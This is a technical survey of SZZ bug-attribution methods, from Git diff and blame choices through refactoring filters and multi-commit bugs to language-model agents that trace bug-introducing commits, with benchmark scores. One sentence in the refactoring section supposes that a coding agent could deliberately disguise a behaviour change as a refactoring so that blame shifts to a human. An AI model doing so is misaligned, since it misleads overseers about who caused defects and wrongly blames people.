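The choice of diff algorithm can also change which commit is blamed, even when the edits are the same. There is often more than one correct way to describe the difference between two versions of a file, so different algorithms may list different lines as removed.

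*How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) compares two of Git's diff algorithms. Myers, the default, goes through both versions of a file in order and pairs identical lines, often including blank lines or brackets that happen to match. Histogram starts with the lines that occur least often, such as a function's declaration, and uses them to divide the file into sections that it compares separately.

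One example comes from a Java program that loads icons. A developer added a check above an existing assignment and reversed a condition below it. Myers matched some of the brackets in the old and new code, so it marked the unchanged assignment as both removed and added. Histogram marked it as unchanged. If the commit had been a bug fix, SZZ would have traced the assignment with Myers but not with Histogram.

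Nugroho and colleagues then ran basic SZZ with each algorithm on the ten Apache projects. The lines SZZ identified as bug-related differed between algorithms for 6.0% to 13.3% of the fixes, depending on the project, and for 9.7% on average.

These percentages describe differences in the lines that SZZ traced. SZZ can trace different lines and still blame the same commit, because one commit may have written both sets. The number of blamed commits hardly changed, from 1,015 to 1,016 in ActiveMQ and from 1,282 to 1,277 in Geronimo, but the commits themselves could still be different.

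Histogram appears to be the better diff algorithm for code. Two of the researchers inspected a random sample of 377 file changes on which Histogram and Myers disagreed. Where the disagreement concerned code, they preferred Histogram's output in 62.6% of cases and Myers's in 16.9%, and rated the two equal in the rest.

Nugroho and colleagues varied the diff algorithm only in the comparison that finds the lines a fix removed. Line blame also compares successive versions of a file, but for years `git blame` had no option to use Histogram. A change to Git by Delpeuch, *blame: make diff algorithm configurable*, added the option but kept Myers as the default. Its description mentions Git 3.0 as a possible time to take steps towards making Histogram the default. Two teams running the same SZZ variant on the same repository could therefore blame different commits if their Git settings differ.

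### Blame for single tokens

Line blame treats a whole line as new when any part of it changes. *cregit* (2019) introduced a method that reports the last commit to change each token (a name, number or symbol in the code). As *An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits* (2024) explains, the method splits the source code into tokens and runs Git's ordinary blame on the result.

Suppose again that D renames `days_late` to `overdue_days`. Token-level blame on line 8 gives:

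```
token           commit  author
if              B       agent
overdue_days    D       Ben
>               B       agent
30              B       agent
```

Ana's fix changes only `>` to `>=`. A version of SZZ that traced removed tokens would follow `>` to B and ignore Ben's new name. It would also blame B if Ben had split the line in two, because the tokens and their order would be the same.

*cregit* compared its method with line blame and, according to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found that line blame identifies the wrong commit more often. The comparison concerned blame in general, so it doesn't show how much the method would improve SZZ.

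Tracing tokens would not solve every problem described so far. If Ana's fix also renamed `invoice`, tracing that token would still lead to commits A and C, which did not introduce the bug. Moved code would still appear new unless Git also detected the move.

### What the filters cost

Risse and Böhme tested the filtered variants on fixes whose guilty commits were known. Their F1 scores were:

| Method | Linux kernel | GitHub, C and C++ | GitHub, Java | Apache, Java |
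|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| RA-SZZ | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

On both Java sets, each additional filter lowered the score, and refactoring detection accounts for only part of the decline in RA-SZZ. The largest drop on the Apache set, from 0.48 to 0.36, came with AG-SZZ, which does not use a refactoring detector. Adding the detector to MA-SZZ lowered the score by another 0.06 on the Apache set and 0.07 on the GitHub Java set.

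On the Apache set, RA-SZZ had lower precision than basic SZZ (0.24 against 0.41) and lower recall (0.36 against 0.58). If it had filtered out only commits that didn't introduce the bug, precision would have risen and recall would not have fallen. The drop in both probably occurs because a variant that wrongly skips the bug-introducing commit goes on to blame an older one, as AG-SZZ did with Mozilla bug 1668755. Each such error adds both a false negative and a false positive.

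The Java sets are small, with 75 GitHub fixes and 243 Apache bugs. Risse and Böhme also used Rosa and colleagues' implementations of the variants, so the scores may partly reflect those implementations. RA-SZZ also scored low in Rosa and colleagues' own test on 80 Java fixes, with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.45. They called the low precision surprising for a method designed to avoid false positives.

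Pokropiński and colleagues found that detecting refactorings had a negligible benefit. They added a refactoring detector to an SZZ tool and tested it on four Java projects. The tool found the same 102 correct matches as before, and the share of its results that were correct rose only from 14.21% to 14.41%. Ignoring deleted comments raised that share to 17.75%. On the largest of the four sets of bugs, the detector increased the running time from about one minute to more than 20.

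Their test may underestimate the detector's value because the bugs came from Defects4J, whose maintainers remove refactorings and other irrelevant changes from each fix by hand. Pokropiński and colleagues warn that the results may not reflect real conditions.

#### Detectors miss some refactorings and invent others

RA-SZZ can only skip refactorings that its detector recognises. Rosa and colleagues' version uses RefactoringMiner, which works only on Java, so RA-SZZ and MA-SZZ have identical scores on the Linux and C sets in the table. This version could not help Ben either, because `billing.py` is a Python file. Lyu and colleagues list extending refactoring filters to languages such as C among the unsolved problems.

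Detectors also make mistakes in the languages they support. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) cites a precision of 98% and a recall of 87% for RefactoringMiner. *RAID* (2021) cites 92% and 80% for RefDiff on Go projects. *RAID* used RefDiff to highlight refactorings for programmers reviewing code at a company, and a manual check found that 13.2% of the reported moves and extractions were false.

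SZZ still blames the person who tidied the code if the refactoring detector misses the change, and it can pass over the person who wrote the bug if the detector mistakes their change for a refactoring. Errors also accumulate when a line has been refactored repeatedly. If a detector finds each refactoring with a probability of 0.87, independently of the others, it finds three successive refactorings of a line with a probability of 0.87³, or about 0.66.

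#### Some refactorings introduce bugs

Refactoring filters assume that a refactoring leaves behaviour unchanged. Campos Neto and colleagues support this with earlier research in which fewer than 1% of refactoring attempts were defective. That rate covers all refactorings, but SZZ examines only lines that a later bug fix removed, where faulty refactorings should be more common.

Rosa and colleagues found an example in the `snake` project. A developer simplified a condition and accidentally left out its `else` branch, which a later fix added. Every SZZ variant failed to identify the commit that introduced the bug, because the lines the fix deleted were unrelated to the bug. Even if line blame had found that commit, a filter that classified it as a refactoring would have discarded it.

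Suppose that, in the running example, Ana's original code had correctly charged the fee at 30 days or more, but the agent mistakenly wrote `>` instead of `>=` when moving that code into a separate function. A detector could classify the agent's commit as a refactoring because most of the code had only moved. RA-SZZ would then skip that commit and blame Ana. An agent could also exploit this weakness deliberately.

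Avoiding this error requires judging whether the change altered the program's behaviour, and some newer methods use a language model to do this.

### Refactoring by coding agents

Coding agents often refactor code. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents. In 26.1% of them, the commit message stated an intention to refactor and a detector found at least one refactoring. These 3,907 commits contained 32,611 refactorings, an average of about eight each.

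The other 11,091 commits, whose messages did not mention refactoring, contained 18,801 refactorings, or 36.6% of the total. A skip list based on commit messages would miss these refactorings. The figures cover only agents' commits, so they don't show whether agents refactor more than people do.

People also edit the code that agents write, as Ben does in the running example. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 repositories, and measured how long each lasted before somebody modified it. When they repeated the analysis while ignoring changes to names, values and formatting, the differences between agents' code and human code changed in size but never in direction.

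Rahman and colleagues found that human developers made most of the modifications to agents' code, whichever way the modifications were counted. When a developer edits a faulty line without fixing the bug, line blame moves from the agent that wrote the line to that developer. The study did not trace bugs, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

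## What happens when a bug or its fix is spread over several commits?

Even if every commit is small and serves a single purpose, SZZ can identify the wrong commit as the cause of a bug, or find none. Two commits may cause the failure together, the fix may add a missing check without removing anything, the first fix may be incomplete, or the cause may be in a file that the fix doesn't change.

### Two commits that cause a bug together

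Suppose that Ana's original line 7 counted the due date itself as the first day late:

```
line  commit  author  text
   7  A       Ana         days_late = (today - invoice.due_date).days + 1
   8  B       agent       if days_late > 30: total += LATE_FEE
```

The agent's condition is correct at this point, because an invoice 30 days past its due date has a `days_late` of 31. In March, Ben's commit C adds the reminder letter and also removes the `+ 1`, so that the program counts days the same way as the letter. From then on, an invoice exactly 30 days late wrongly carries no fee, because the condition no longer matches the way days are counted. Either line would be correct if the other were changed to match it.

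Ana can repair the fee in several ways, and her choice decides who gets the blame:

| Ana's repair | Basic SZZ | R-SZZ | L-SZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes `>` to `>=` on line 8 | B | B | B |
| Restores the `+ 1` on line 7 | C | C | C |
| Replaces both lines with one comparison of dates | B, C | C | C |

If B and C both count as bug-introducing commits, basic SZZ has a recall of 1/2 for either one-line repair and 1 for the repair that replaces both lines. R-SZZ and L-SZZ return only one commit, so their recall cannot exceed 1/2. When both lines change, R-SZZ picks C because it is the later commit, and L-SZZ picks C because it is the larger one.

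Whether both commits should be blamed depends partly on the definition. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) require a correct answer to include every commit whose change is necessary for the failure, even if that commit would not fail by itself. Their tool generates 279 small artificial Git histories with known answers and tests SZZ programs on them. In one history, two commits each write part of a faulty condition, and the fix corrects both parts. Line blame finds only the later commit, but token-level blame finds both.

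In 46 of the histories, two or three commits introduced the bug, and none of 26 simple rules (such as always blaming the second commit) identifies them correctly. Basic SZZ identified them correctly in none of the 46 histories with line-level blame and in 11 with token-level blame. None of the nine program configurations that Higo and colleagues tested succeeded on any of the other 35.

Artificial histories cannot show how often bugs come from several commits in practice. Linux kernel developers add a "Fixes:" line to their fixes to name the commit that caused the bug. Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 fixes with this line, and 96.1% of them name a single commit. At Mozilla, only 121 of 5,348 bugs came from more than one earlier piece of work.

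These figures may be too low, because a developer filling in such a label may name only the main bug-inducing commit. Lyu and colleagues leave open whether the Linux figure reflects the bugs or the project's labelling habits. The average number of bug-inducing commits per fix also varies between datasets. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.46 for a set of Apache bugs and 1.04 for Linux.

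### Fixes that only add lines

Now suppose that the agent's line 8 has the right threshold but charges the fee even when the customer has disputed the invoice. Ana fixes this by inserting a guard, a check that stops the function early:

```
+     if invoice.disputed: return total
      if days_late >= 30: total += LATE_FEE
```

The fix removes no lines, so SZZ(F) is empty and nobody gets the blame. Ana could have made the same repair by editing line 8:

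```
-     if days_late >= 30: total += LATE_FEE
+     if days_late >= 30 and not invoice.disputed: total += LATE_FEE
```

The program would behave identically, but SZZ would correctly identify B. Tracing tokens instead of lines would miss B again, because this version only inserts tokens. Token-level SZZ identified no commit in 63 of the 279 artificial histories, compared with 18 for line-based SZZ. No configuration identified a commit in any of the 14 omission or deletion histories in which the fix only adds code.

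In *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes*, Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh (2021) found that the share of fixes that only added lines ranged from 5.66% to 11.72% across 14 Apache projects, with a median of 7.64%. They classified 142 such fixes from ActiveMQ, and 46.5% added a check, for example for a missing value.

The share is higher in the Linux kernel, where Lyu and colleagues found that 17.47% of fixes are ghost commits of this kind. Excluding them raised basic SZZ's recall from 0.58 to 0.70.

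One remedy is to trace nearby lines that the fix did not change. A-SZZ, by Sahal and Tosun, traces the whole block of code around the added lines. Rezk and colleagues instead follow the data. For a new check, they find the variable it tests and trace the lines that create or change that variable. They examined the results for ActiveMQ by hand and found a precision of 0.753 for their method and 0.358 for A-SZZ. They counted a blamed commit as correct unless it clearly could not have contributed to the bug, and this lenient standard raises both figures.

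Neither remedy works well for Ana's guard. A-SZZ would trace the whole function and blame both A and B. The data-based method would trace `invoice` to the line where it enters the function, which Ana wrote, and would blame only A. The agent's mistake was leaving out a condition, and no line that mentions `invoice` contains that mistake.

A commit that introduces a bug can also be untraceable if it only removes lines. If the guard had existed from the start and the agent had deleted it as unnecessary, that commit would have left no lines for line blame to find. Commits that only remove lines make up 5.3% of all Linux commits but only 0.73% of those that developers named as the source of a bug, so they are a much smaller problem than fixes that only add lines.

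### Incomplete repairs

A first repair often fixes only part of a problem. Suppose the accountant's April report makes two complaints about line 8: an invoice exactly 30 days late carried no fee, and a disputed invoice did carry one. Ben reads the first complaint and changes `>` to `>=` in commit E. A week later Ana notices the second complaint and, in fix F, adds `and not invoice.disputed` to the same line.

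SZZ correctly traces Ben's repair to B. But Ana's fix removes the line as Ben left it, so SZZ(F) = {E}, which blames Ben for a condition that the agent left out.

The date filter does not restore the blame to B. Ben made E after the report, so a strict filter discards it and leaves no candidates. The 2005 rule keeps E because E is itself a fix. If Ana had opened a new report for the second complaint, even the strict filter would keep E, because E would be older than that report.

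Lyu and colleagues describe a case in Linux where one commit failed to fix a bug and a later commit fixed it. The developer named the commit that originally introduced the bug as the cause, but SZZ identified the failed repair instead. In a random sample of 383 labelled Linux fixes, 11 (3%) had an intermediate repair that did not fully fix the bug.

Ruling out every first repair as the cause of a bug would also be wrong, because some first repairs introduce new bugs. In Apache Pig, a developer committed a repair on 19 September for bug PIG-942, which had been reported on 3 September. Four days after the repair, a commenter on the report pointed out that it could cause a crash, and a second commit fixed this on 25 September. The date filter ruled out the first repair because it came after the report, even though it had introduced the fault that the second commit removed.

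Rezk and colleagues found that filters of all kinds removed every candidate commit for 0.35% to 14.49% of fixes, depending on the project, with a median of 5.46%. They suggest allowing candidates from a limited period after the bug report, though this leaves more commits to check.

Rezk and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Park and colleagues in which 22% to 33% of the resolved bugs in three systems needed more than one attempt to fix. Not all of these bugs are misattributed, because SZZ blames the first fix only if a later fix removes lines that the first one added.

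SZZ has to run line blame more than once to find commits older than an intermediate repair. Lyu and colleagues built TC-SZZ, which traces each removed line back to its first appearance and returns every commit along the way. For Ana's fix, it would return A, B and E if it matched line 8 to one of Ana's older lines, and only B and E otherwise. In Linux, it found a bug-introducing commit for 3,115 of the 17,552 fixes where basic SZZ had failed for reasons other than ghost commits.

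Tracing lines further back produces a longer list of commits, including more that did not introduce the bug. *SZZBench* shows this with SZZ Unleashed, which by default follows each line two steps further back. That setting had the highest recall of any configuration, 0.771, but a precision of only 0.518. With a single step, recall was 0.669 and precision was 0.765.

### Bugs introduced in another file

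Suppose that the agent's line 8 is entirely correct and takes the amount of the fee from `LATE_FEE`, a value defined in `settings.py`. In March Ben changes that value from dollars to cents. He updates the other files that use it but forgets `billing.py`, so customers pay a hundred times too much. Ana repairs line 8:

```
-     if days_late >= 30: total += LATE_FEE
+     if days_late >= 30: total += LATE_FEE / 100
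```

SZZ blames B, so this time it attributes a person's mistake to the agent. Ben's commit never touched `billing.py`, so tracing that file's history cannot reach it. Lyu and colleagues found a Linux bug with the same cause. A developer changed a constant that several files shared and left one of them without the necessary unit conversion.

They sorted all 76,046 Linux fixes by what happened when they ran basic SZZ:

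| Result of basic SZZ | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Finds every guilty commit | 57.66% |
| Finds some of the guilty commits | 1.32% |
| Finds none: the fix only adds lines | 17.47% |
| Finds none: the guilty commit only removed lines | 0.47% |
| Finds none: the guilty commit is further back in a removed line's history | 4.10% |
| Finds none: the guilty commit is elsewhere in the same function's history | 6.57% |
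| Finds none: the guilty commit is elsewhere in the same file's history | 5.21% |
| Finds none: the guilty commit is in another file | 7.20% |

The 57.66% includes fixes for which SZZ also flagged commits that did not introduce the bug. The 7.20% understates how often the bug and its fix are in different files, because the table counts a fix that only adds lines as a ghost commit even when the bug began in a different file. Over 13% of the bug-introducing commits share no file with the fix.

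In 1,164 of 5,348 cases at Mozilla (22%), the fix changed none of the files changed by the work that caused the bug. In 367 of those cases, the two had no directory in common either. Language-model agents that search the whole repository can find some of the bug-causing commits in these cross-file cases, but they still miss most of them.

Some bugs are not introduced by any commit. *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* counted 45 such bugs at Mozilla, which typically appeared after a change to outside software. In one case, Mozilla's code needed a few extra instructions after developers reinstalled the operating system on a machine.

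### Blaming pull requests or work items

Some of these problems shrink if SZZ attributes a bug to a group of commits instead of a single one. The group can be a pull request or a work item, which is a task in the project's tracker and all the commits made for it. Rezk and colleagues cite a finding that a median of 29% of work items in 14 systems contained at least two commits.

*SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* runs SZZ on every commit in the group that fixed a bug, then blames each group that contains at least one of the resulting candidates. If two commits in the same pull request caused a bug together, finding either one is enough. Blaming groups can also help, though only by luck, when the bug was introduced in a file the fix didn't change. If a pull request introduced a bug in `settings.py` and also changed an unrelated line of `billing.py`, tracing the `billing.py` line would lead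 to the right pull request.

Grouping commits by work item could also help with incomplete repairs. If Ben's commit E and Ana's fix F belong to the same work item, SZZ traces E to B and F to E. A tool could then discard E, because it is part of the repair, and keep only B.

However, a larger group of commits also gives SZZ more unrelated lines to trace. If Ana puts her fix and the renaming of `invoice` into separate commits of one pull request, and SZZ is run on both commits, it blames A, B and C, as it did when she tangled the two changes in one commit.

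The Mozilla results come close to a test of blame by work item, because the study grouped all the commits that developers made for each issue. Precision and recall therefore refer to these groups:

| Mozilla bugs | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,348 | Basic SZZ | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| All 5,348 | L-SZZ | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| All 5,348 | R-SZZ | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
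| 1,586 with one commit on each side | Basic SZZ | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 1,586 with one commit on each side | L-SZZ | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1,586 with one commit on each side | R-SZZ | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Basic SZZ is the best of these methods when the fix and its cause are single commits, but its precision falls by two thirds on the full set. R-SZZ loses less because it returns only one candidate for each fixing commit. The two sets contain different bugs, so the size of the groups may not explain the whole difference. The study did not score the same Mozilla bugs both by commit and by group, a comparison that would show whether blaming groups is more accurate.

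*SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* also tested how much unrelated commits in a fix matter, using 145 bugs from Rosa and colleagues' data. Basic SZZ had a precision of 0.09 and a recall of 0.51. When the researchers used the known answers to remove every fixing commit that led only to wrong groups, precision rose to 0.29 and recall stayed the same. A classifier that picked out the useful commits without those answers achieved much smaller gains.

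Only these 145 bugs remained of the original 1,930. The researchers had to discard 1,680 because the fix or the commit that introduced the bug did not belong to any pull request. A policy of blaming only pull requests would have left many of those bugs unattributed.

Other methods use groups of commits at different stages. *PR-SZZ* (2022) uses pull requests to link bug reports to the code that fixed them, whereas earlier versions relied on commit messages. WIA-SZZ, a "work item aware" variant that *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) cites, applies work items to SZZ itself.

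### What a squashed merge does to the record

If a project squashes a pull request when merging it, the main branch does not contain the separate commits, so SZZ cannot distinguish the steps.

Suppose the agent opens a pull request that adds the late-fee line with the correct `>=`, and Ben accidentally changes it to `>` in a second commit to the same pull request. If the project keeps both commits, SZZ traces Ana's later fix to Ben. If the project squashes them into one commit under the agent's name, SZZ attributes the bug to the agent, even though the final code is the same.

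Squashing the fix can help or harm attribution. It helps if Ben's incomplete repair E and Ana's fix F are in one pull request, because the squashed commit replaces the agent's original line directly with the final version. SZZ then correctly blames B, and E is never a candidate.

If Ana's pull request instead combines the guard for disputed invoices with the renaming of `invoice`, squashing makes the result worse. The guard alone gives SZZ nothing to trace, but the squashed commit also removes the six lines that contained the old name, so SZZ blames A and C, which are unrelated to the bug. SZZ still misses B because line 8 does not mention `invoice`.

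### One change with several identifiers

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string it computes from the commit's contents, including its author, dates, message and parent (the commit before it). Rebasing a commit changes its parent, so Git gives the rebased version a new hash. The new version also gets a new hash when developers cherry-pick a commit (copy it onto another branch) or backport it (adapt it for an older release).

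Suppose the company cherry-picks B onto the branch for an older release, where it becomes B′. When the accountant reports the missing fee, Ana fixes the bug on both branches. SZZ blames B on the main branch and B′ on the release branch. Counting blamed commit identifiers would attribute two defects to the agent for one mistake. If the company's list of the agent's commits came only from the main branch, B′ would not be on it, and only the defect from B would be counted.

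The same mismatch affects the data used to test SZZ. Lyu and colleagues found 1,337 Linux fixes whose "Fixes:" line gave an identifier that did not exist on the main branch. Some developers had made formatting errors, while others had cited commits that existed only on another branch or that a rebase had since replaced. The study excluded these fixes, but a comparison that included them could count SZZ's result as wrong even when it was the right change under its current identifier.

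Pull request numbers can be ambiguous as well. A fork, a separate copy of a project, starts its own numbering, so pull request 12 in the fork may be unrelated to pull request 12 in the original project. When developers import changes from a fork, GitHub can return pull request numbers from both repositories for the same commit, or unrelated commits that share a number. A tool that blames pull requests therefore has to record which repository each number belongs to.

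## How often do SZZ and its successors name the right commit?

On some test sets, basic SZZ flags more wrong commits than right ones, while the best methods built on language models are right about four times in five. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (October 2026), Kondo and colleagues ran eleven methods on 79 bug fixes in Java projects. Basic SZZ found the bug-introducing commit for 52 of the fixes, but 134 of the 186 commits it flagged (72%) were wrong. The best method, a coding agent that searched the repository freely, found the right commit for about 61 of the 79 fixes and flagged about 19 wrong ones.

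Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the oracle, and others come from disagreement about what it means to introduce a bug.

### Where the right answers come from

Most recent studies use the same three oracles. The largest consists of Linux kernel fixes whose "Fixes:" line identifies the commit that introduced the bug, a practice that began in October 2013. Several studies test on the same 1,500 of these fixes.

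A language model may have seen such labels during training. Risse and Böhme therefore collected 5,275 Linux fixes dated from September 2025 to January 2026, after the training data of their model, Claude Opus 4.5, ended in August 2025. They tested their method on 100 of these fixes. It scored 0.81 on them and 0.77 on the older ones, so memorised labels do not explain its accuracy. The model may still have seen the bug-introducing commits themselves, many of which are years older than their fixes.

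Rosa and colleagues built the GitHub oracle by searching for fixes whose messages name the commit that introduced the bug, then checking those messages by hand. Recent studies use the 361 fixes in C and Java. Wen and colleagues (2019) traced 333 bugs in seven projects by hand for the Apache oracle, and later studies use about 240 of them.

The Linux and GitHub oracles rely on developers to name the commit that introduced each bug, so they leave out bugs whose origin nobody established. Those bugs may also be harder for SZZ to trace.

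The messages that supply the right answers can also reveal them to the language model being tested. Researchers remove the bug-introducing commit's identifier before the test, but Kondo and colleagues found that 32 of their 79 messages contained other clues, such as the date, the author or a description of the change. In one message, from a project that handles chemical data, the writer said that the bug-introducing commit had renamed chemical species and took the blame for it. Kondo and colleagues removed both clues and kept the description of the symptom. Earlier tests of agents removed only identifiers and tags, so the agents' scores on the GitHub oracle may be slightly too high.

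### Why the same method gets different scores

On the 75 Java fixes in the GitHub oracle, basic SZZ has a recall of 0.68 in both Risse and Böhme's results and the AgentSZZ paper by Lyu and colleagues. However, Risse and Böhme report a precision of 0.48, while Lyu and colleagues report 0.285. Risse and Böhme calculate precision for each fix and average the results, whereas Lyu and colleagues pool the accusations from all fixes before calculating it.

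Suppose Ana makes two fixes. For the first, SZZ names one commit, correctly. The second is tangled, and SZZ names nine commits, one of which introduced the bug. Precision averaged over the two fixes is (1 + 1/9)/2, or 0.56. Pooling the named commits gives two correct out of ten, or 0.20. Averaging limits the tangled fix's effect to half the score, however many commits SZZ names for it.

Averaging and pooling can rank the methods differently. On the same 75 fixes, basic SZZ has a higher F1 than R-SZZ with averaging (0.57 against 0.47), but R-SZZ scores higher with pooling (0.500 against 0.401) because it never returns more than one commit per fix. AG-SZZ also scores below basic SZZ on this set with averaging but above it with pooling (0.470 against 0.401), although it is slightly behind in Kondo and colleagues' pooled results (0.363 against 0.392). RA-SZZ scores below basic SZZ on Java code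 with either calculation.

Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know how the method performs on a typical fix. A developer who could be blamed needs the pooled figure, because it gives the share of blamed commits that did not introduce the bug.

A second source of variation is the rule for deciding what counts as a correct answer. Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, in *How Bugs Are Born*, traced bugs by hand in ElasticSearch, a search engine, and Nova, a component of the OpenStack cloud software. They then scored basic SZZ on 46 Nova fixes under three rules:

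| Rule for counting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrongly blamed commit counts as an error | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| A fix counts as correct only if SZZ blames the guilty commit and no other | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| A fix counts as correct if the guilty commit is anywhere on the list | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The most lenient rule suits a developer who will read the list of candidates anyway, but it would badly overstate the accuracy of a system that penalises every author on that list.

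### How the newer methods work

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, compared the bug-introducing commits for 2,102 fixes from the three oracles with the commits that line blame returns. Blame on the removed lines returned 57.2% of the bug-introducing commits. Another 10.3% were older than the blamed commits, and 17.7% came between the blamed commits and the fix. A further 14.1% belonged to fixes with no removed lines to trace, and the remaining 0.7% were on parallel branches. Even a perfect rule for choosing among basic SZZ's candidates would therefore miss 42.8% of the bug-introducing commits.

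#### LLM4SZZ

LLM4SZZ slightly extends line blame and uses a language model to choose among the results. In one of its two modes, the model picks the faulty statements to trace. In the other, the method also runs line blame on the surrounding lines or the whole function, which gives it some candidates even when a fix only adds code. The model then compares the code before and after each candidate commit.

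A stronger model hardly helps LLM4SZZ. When Risse and Böhme replaced its default model, GPT-4o-mini, its F1 on Linux went from 0.64 to 0.61 with GPT-5.2 and 0.65 with Claude Opus 4.5. This is probably because the model can choose only from the commits that line blame supplies. Kondo and colleagues found 15 fixes for which LLM4SZZ missed the bug-introducing commit and unrestricted search found it. In 11 of them, that commit was never among LLM4SZZ's candidates.

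#### AgentSZZ and AgenticSZZ

AgentSZZ, by Lyu and colleagues, gives the model tools and lets it choose each step, for up to 15 turns. The model normally starts with line blame. If the blamed commit is a refactoring or otherwise harmless, it can trace further back, follow a function's history, find commits that added or removed a given string, or search the whole codebase.

One Linux fix changed a storage driver, although the fault lay in a shared library that a developer had rewritten four years earlier. Line blame led the agent to a commit that refactored the driver. The agent then searched the codebase for the function the driver called, found the function's earlier name, and followed its history back to the rewrite.

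Such searches find some commits that line blame cannot. AgentSZZ found 37% of the bug-introducing commits that were outside the history of the files in the fix, compared with 14% for LLM4SZZ. When the fix only added lines, AgentSZZ found 64%, compared with 41% for LLM4SZZ.

AgenticSZZ, by Shi and colleagues, first builds a graph that connects commits to the files and functions they changed. It builds the graph by following file histories backwards from the fix and from the commits that line blame returns, up to 200 commits. A program then ranks the candidates, placing directly blamed commits first, and an agent investigates the top 20. To control costs, the agent can read the diffs of at most three of them.

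AgenticSZZ needs a capable model. It scored 0.669 across all three oracles with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.751 with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With three smaller models, it scored worse on the GitHub and Apache fixes than a rule that always blames the most recent commit returned by line blame. The smaller models made fewer checks and tended to accept the initial ranking.

#### SZZ-Agent and Simple-SZZ-Agent

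Risse and Böhme's SZZ-Agent first has a model judge the candidates from basic SZZ. If the model accepts none, or there are none, the agent collects every earlier commit to the files changed in the fix. It reads the code as it stood halfway through that history and decides whether the bug was already present. It then discards the half that cannot contain the commit that introduced the bug, and repeats this until about 30 candidates remain. Then it picks one.

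Risse and Böhme found that the halving was unnecessary. When the agent chose directly from the whole list, its F1 on the recent Linux fixes rose from 0.81 to 0.82 and the cost fell from $0.67 to $0.33 per fix. They used this finding to build Simple-SZZ-Agent, which puts the diffs of all the candidates in a folder and asks an agent to find the commit that introduced the bug. It does not run line blame.

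The best combination tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the open-source agent program OpenHands, scored 0.86 on the 100 recent Linux fixes. MiniMax-M2.5, a much cheaper model, scored 0.79 at $0.04 per fix. Simple-SZZ-Agent cannot find a bug-introducing commit that changed none of the files in the fix, which rules out 5.5% to 13.2% of fixes, depending on the oracle.

#### Free search with Claude Code

Kondo and colleagues removed the prepared list as well. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a copy of the repository that ended at the fix, along with the fix's diff and edited message. They asked it to identify the commit or commits that introduced the bug, without suggesting how. The agent could run ordinary commands but had no internet access.

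### The scores compared

The table gives F1 scores. Where a cell has a slash, the first figure is the average over fixes and the second is calculated from all fixes pooled together. For the last column, Kondo and colleagues ran every language-model method on the same 79 Java fixes with Claude Sonnet 5 and pooled the results.

| Method | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache, Java | 79 Java fixes, same model |
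|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 0.54 / 0.507 | 0.53 / 0.466 | 0.57 / 0.401 | 0.48 / 0.318 | 0.392 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.64 / 0.588 | 0.63 / 0.663 | 0.55 / 0.587 | 0.51 / 0.482 | 0.606 |
| AgentSZZ | – / 0.748 | – / 0.815 | – / 0.735 | – / 0.556 | 0.685 |
| AgenticSZZ | – / 0.682 | – / 0.779 | – / 0.788 | – / 0.468 | – |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 / – | 0.75 / – | 0.67 / – | 0.60 / – | 0.635 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 / – | 0.75 / – | 0.75 / – | 0.65 / – | 0.696 |
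| Claude Code, free search | – | – | – | – | 0.771 |

Only the last column compares the agents on equal terms. The other columns come from studies that used different models and samples, such as 200 Linux fixes for the averaged scores and 1,500 for the pooled ones. Kondo and colleagues left AgenticSZZ out because two of its first three cases reached the spending limit.

AgentSZZ and Simple-SZZ-Agent both scored about 0.05 lower in Kondo and colleagues' test than in their own papers, on nearly the same Java fixes. One reason may be that Kondo and colleagues deleted the extra clues from the messages. They also used different models and removed a check from Simple-SZZ-Agent that stopped the search whenever the known answer was missing from the candidates. A real user could not run that check without already knowing the answer.

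All the methods do worst on the Apache bugs. These bugs were more often introduced by several commits, and the agents usually name only one. Their fixes are also larger. Of the Apache commits that line blame can reach directly, 30% belong to fixes that remove at least ten lines and lead to at least three candidate commits.

Free search's lead over Simple-SZZ-Agent is statistically significant but comes from only 79 fixes in one language. It also appears to depend on the model. When Lyu and colleagues ran a general-purpose agent, mini-SWE-agent, with the smaller GPT-5-mini, it found only 16% of the bug-introducing commits in the GitHub Java set. The model ran many commands without settling on an answer, and did far better with AgentSZZ's specialised tools.

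### Searching by short patterns and commit messages

Risse and Böhme recorded how Simple-SZZ-Agent handled lists of hundreds or thousands of candidate commits. It searched them for short pieces of text, with a median length of 21 characters, instead of reading them in order. About 48% of the searches used text from lines the fix had removed, and 44% used text from the fix's commit message.

One Linux fix replaced a call to `fsleep()` that was not allowed at that point in the program. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. Another fix only added a check for a missing value, so basic SZZ had nothing to trace. The agent took a function name from the message and found the commit that had introduced the function.

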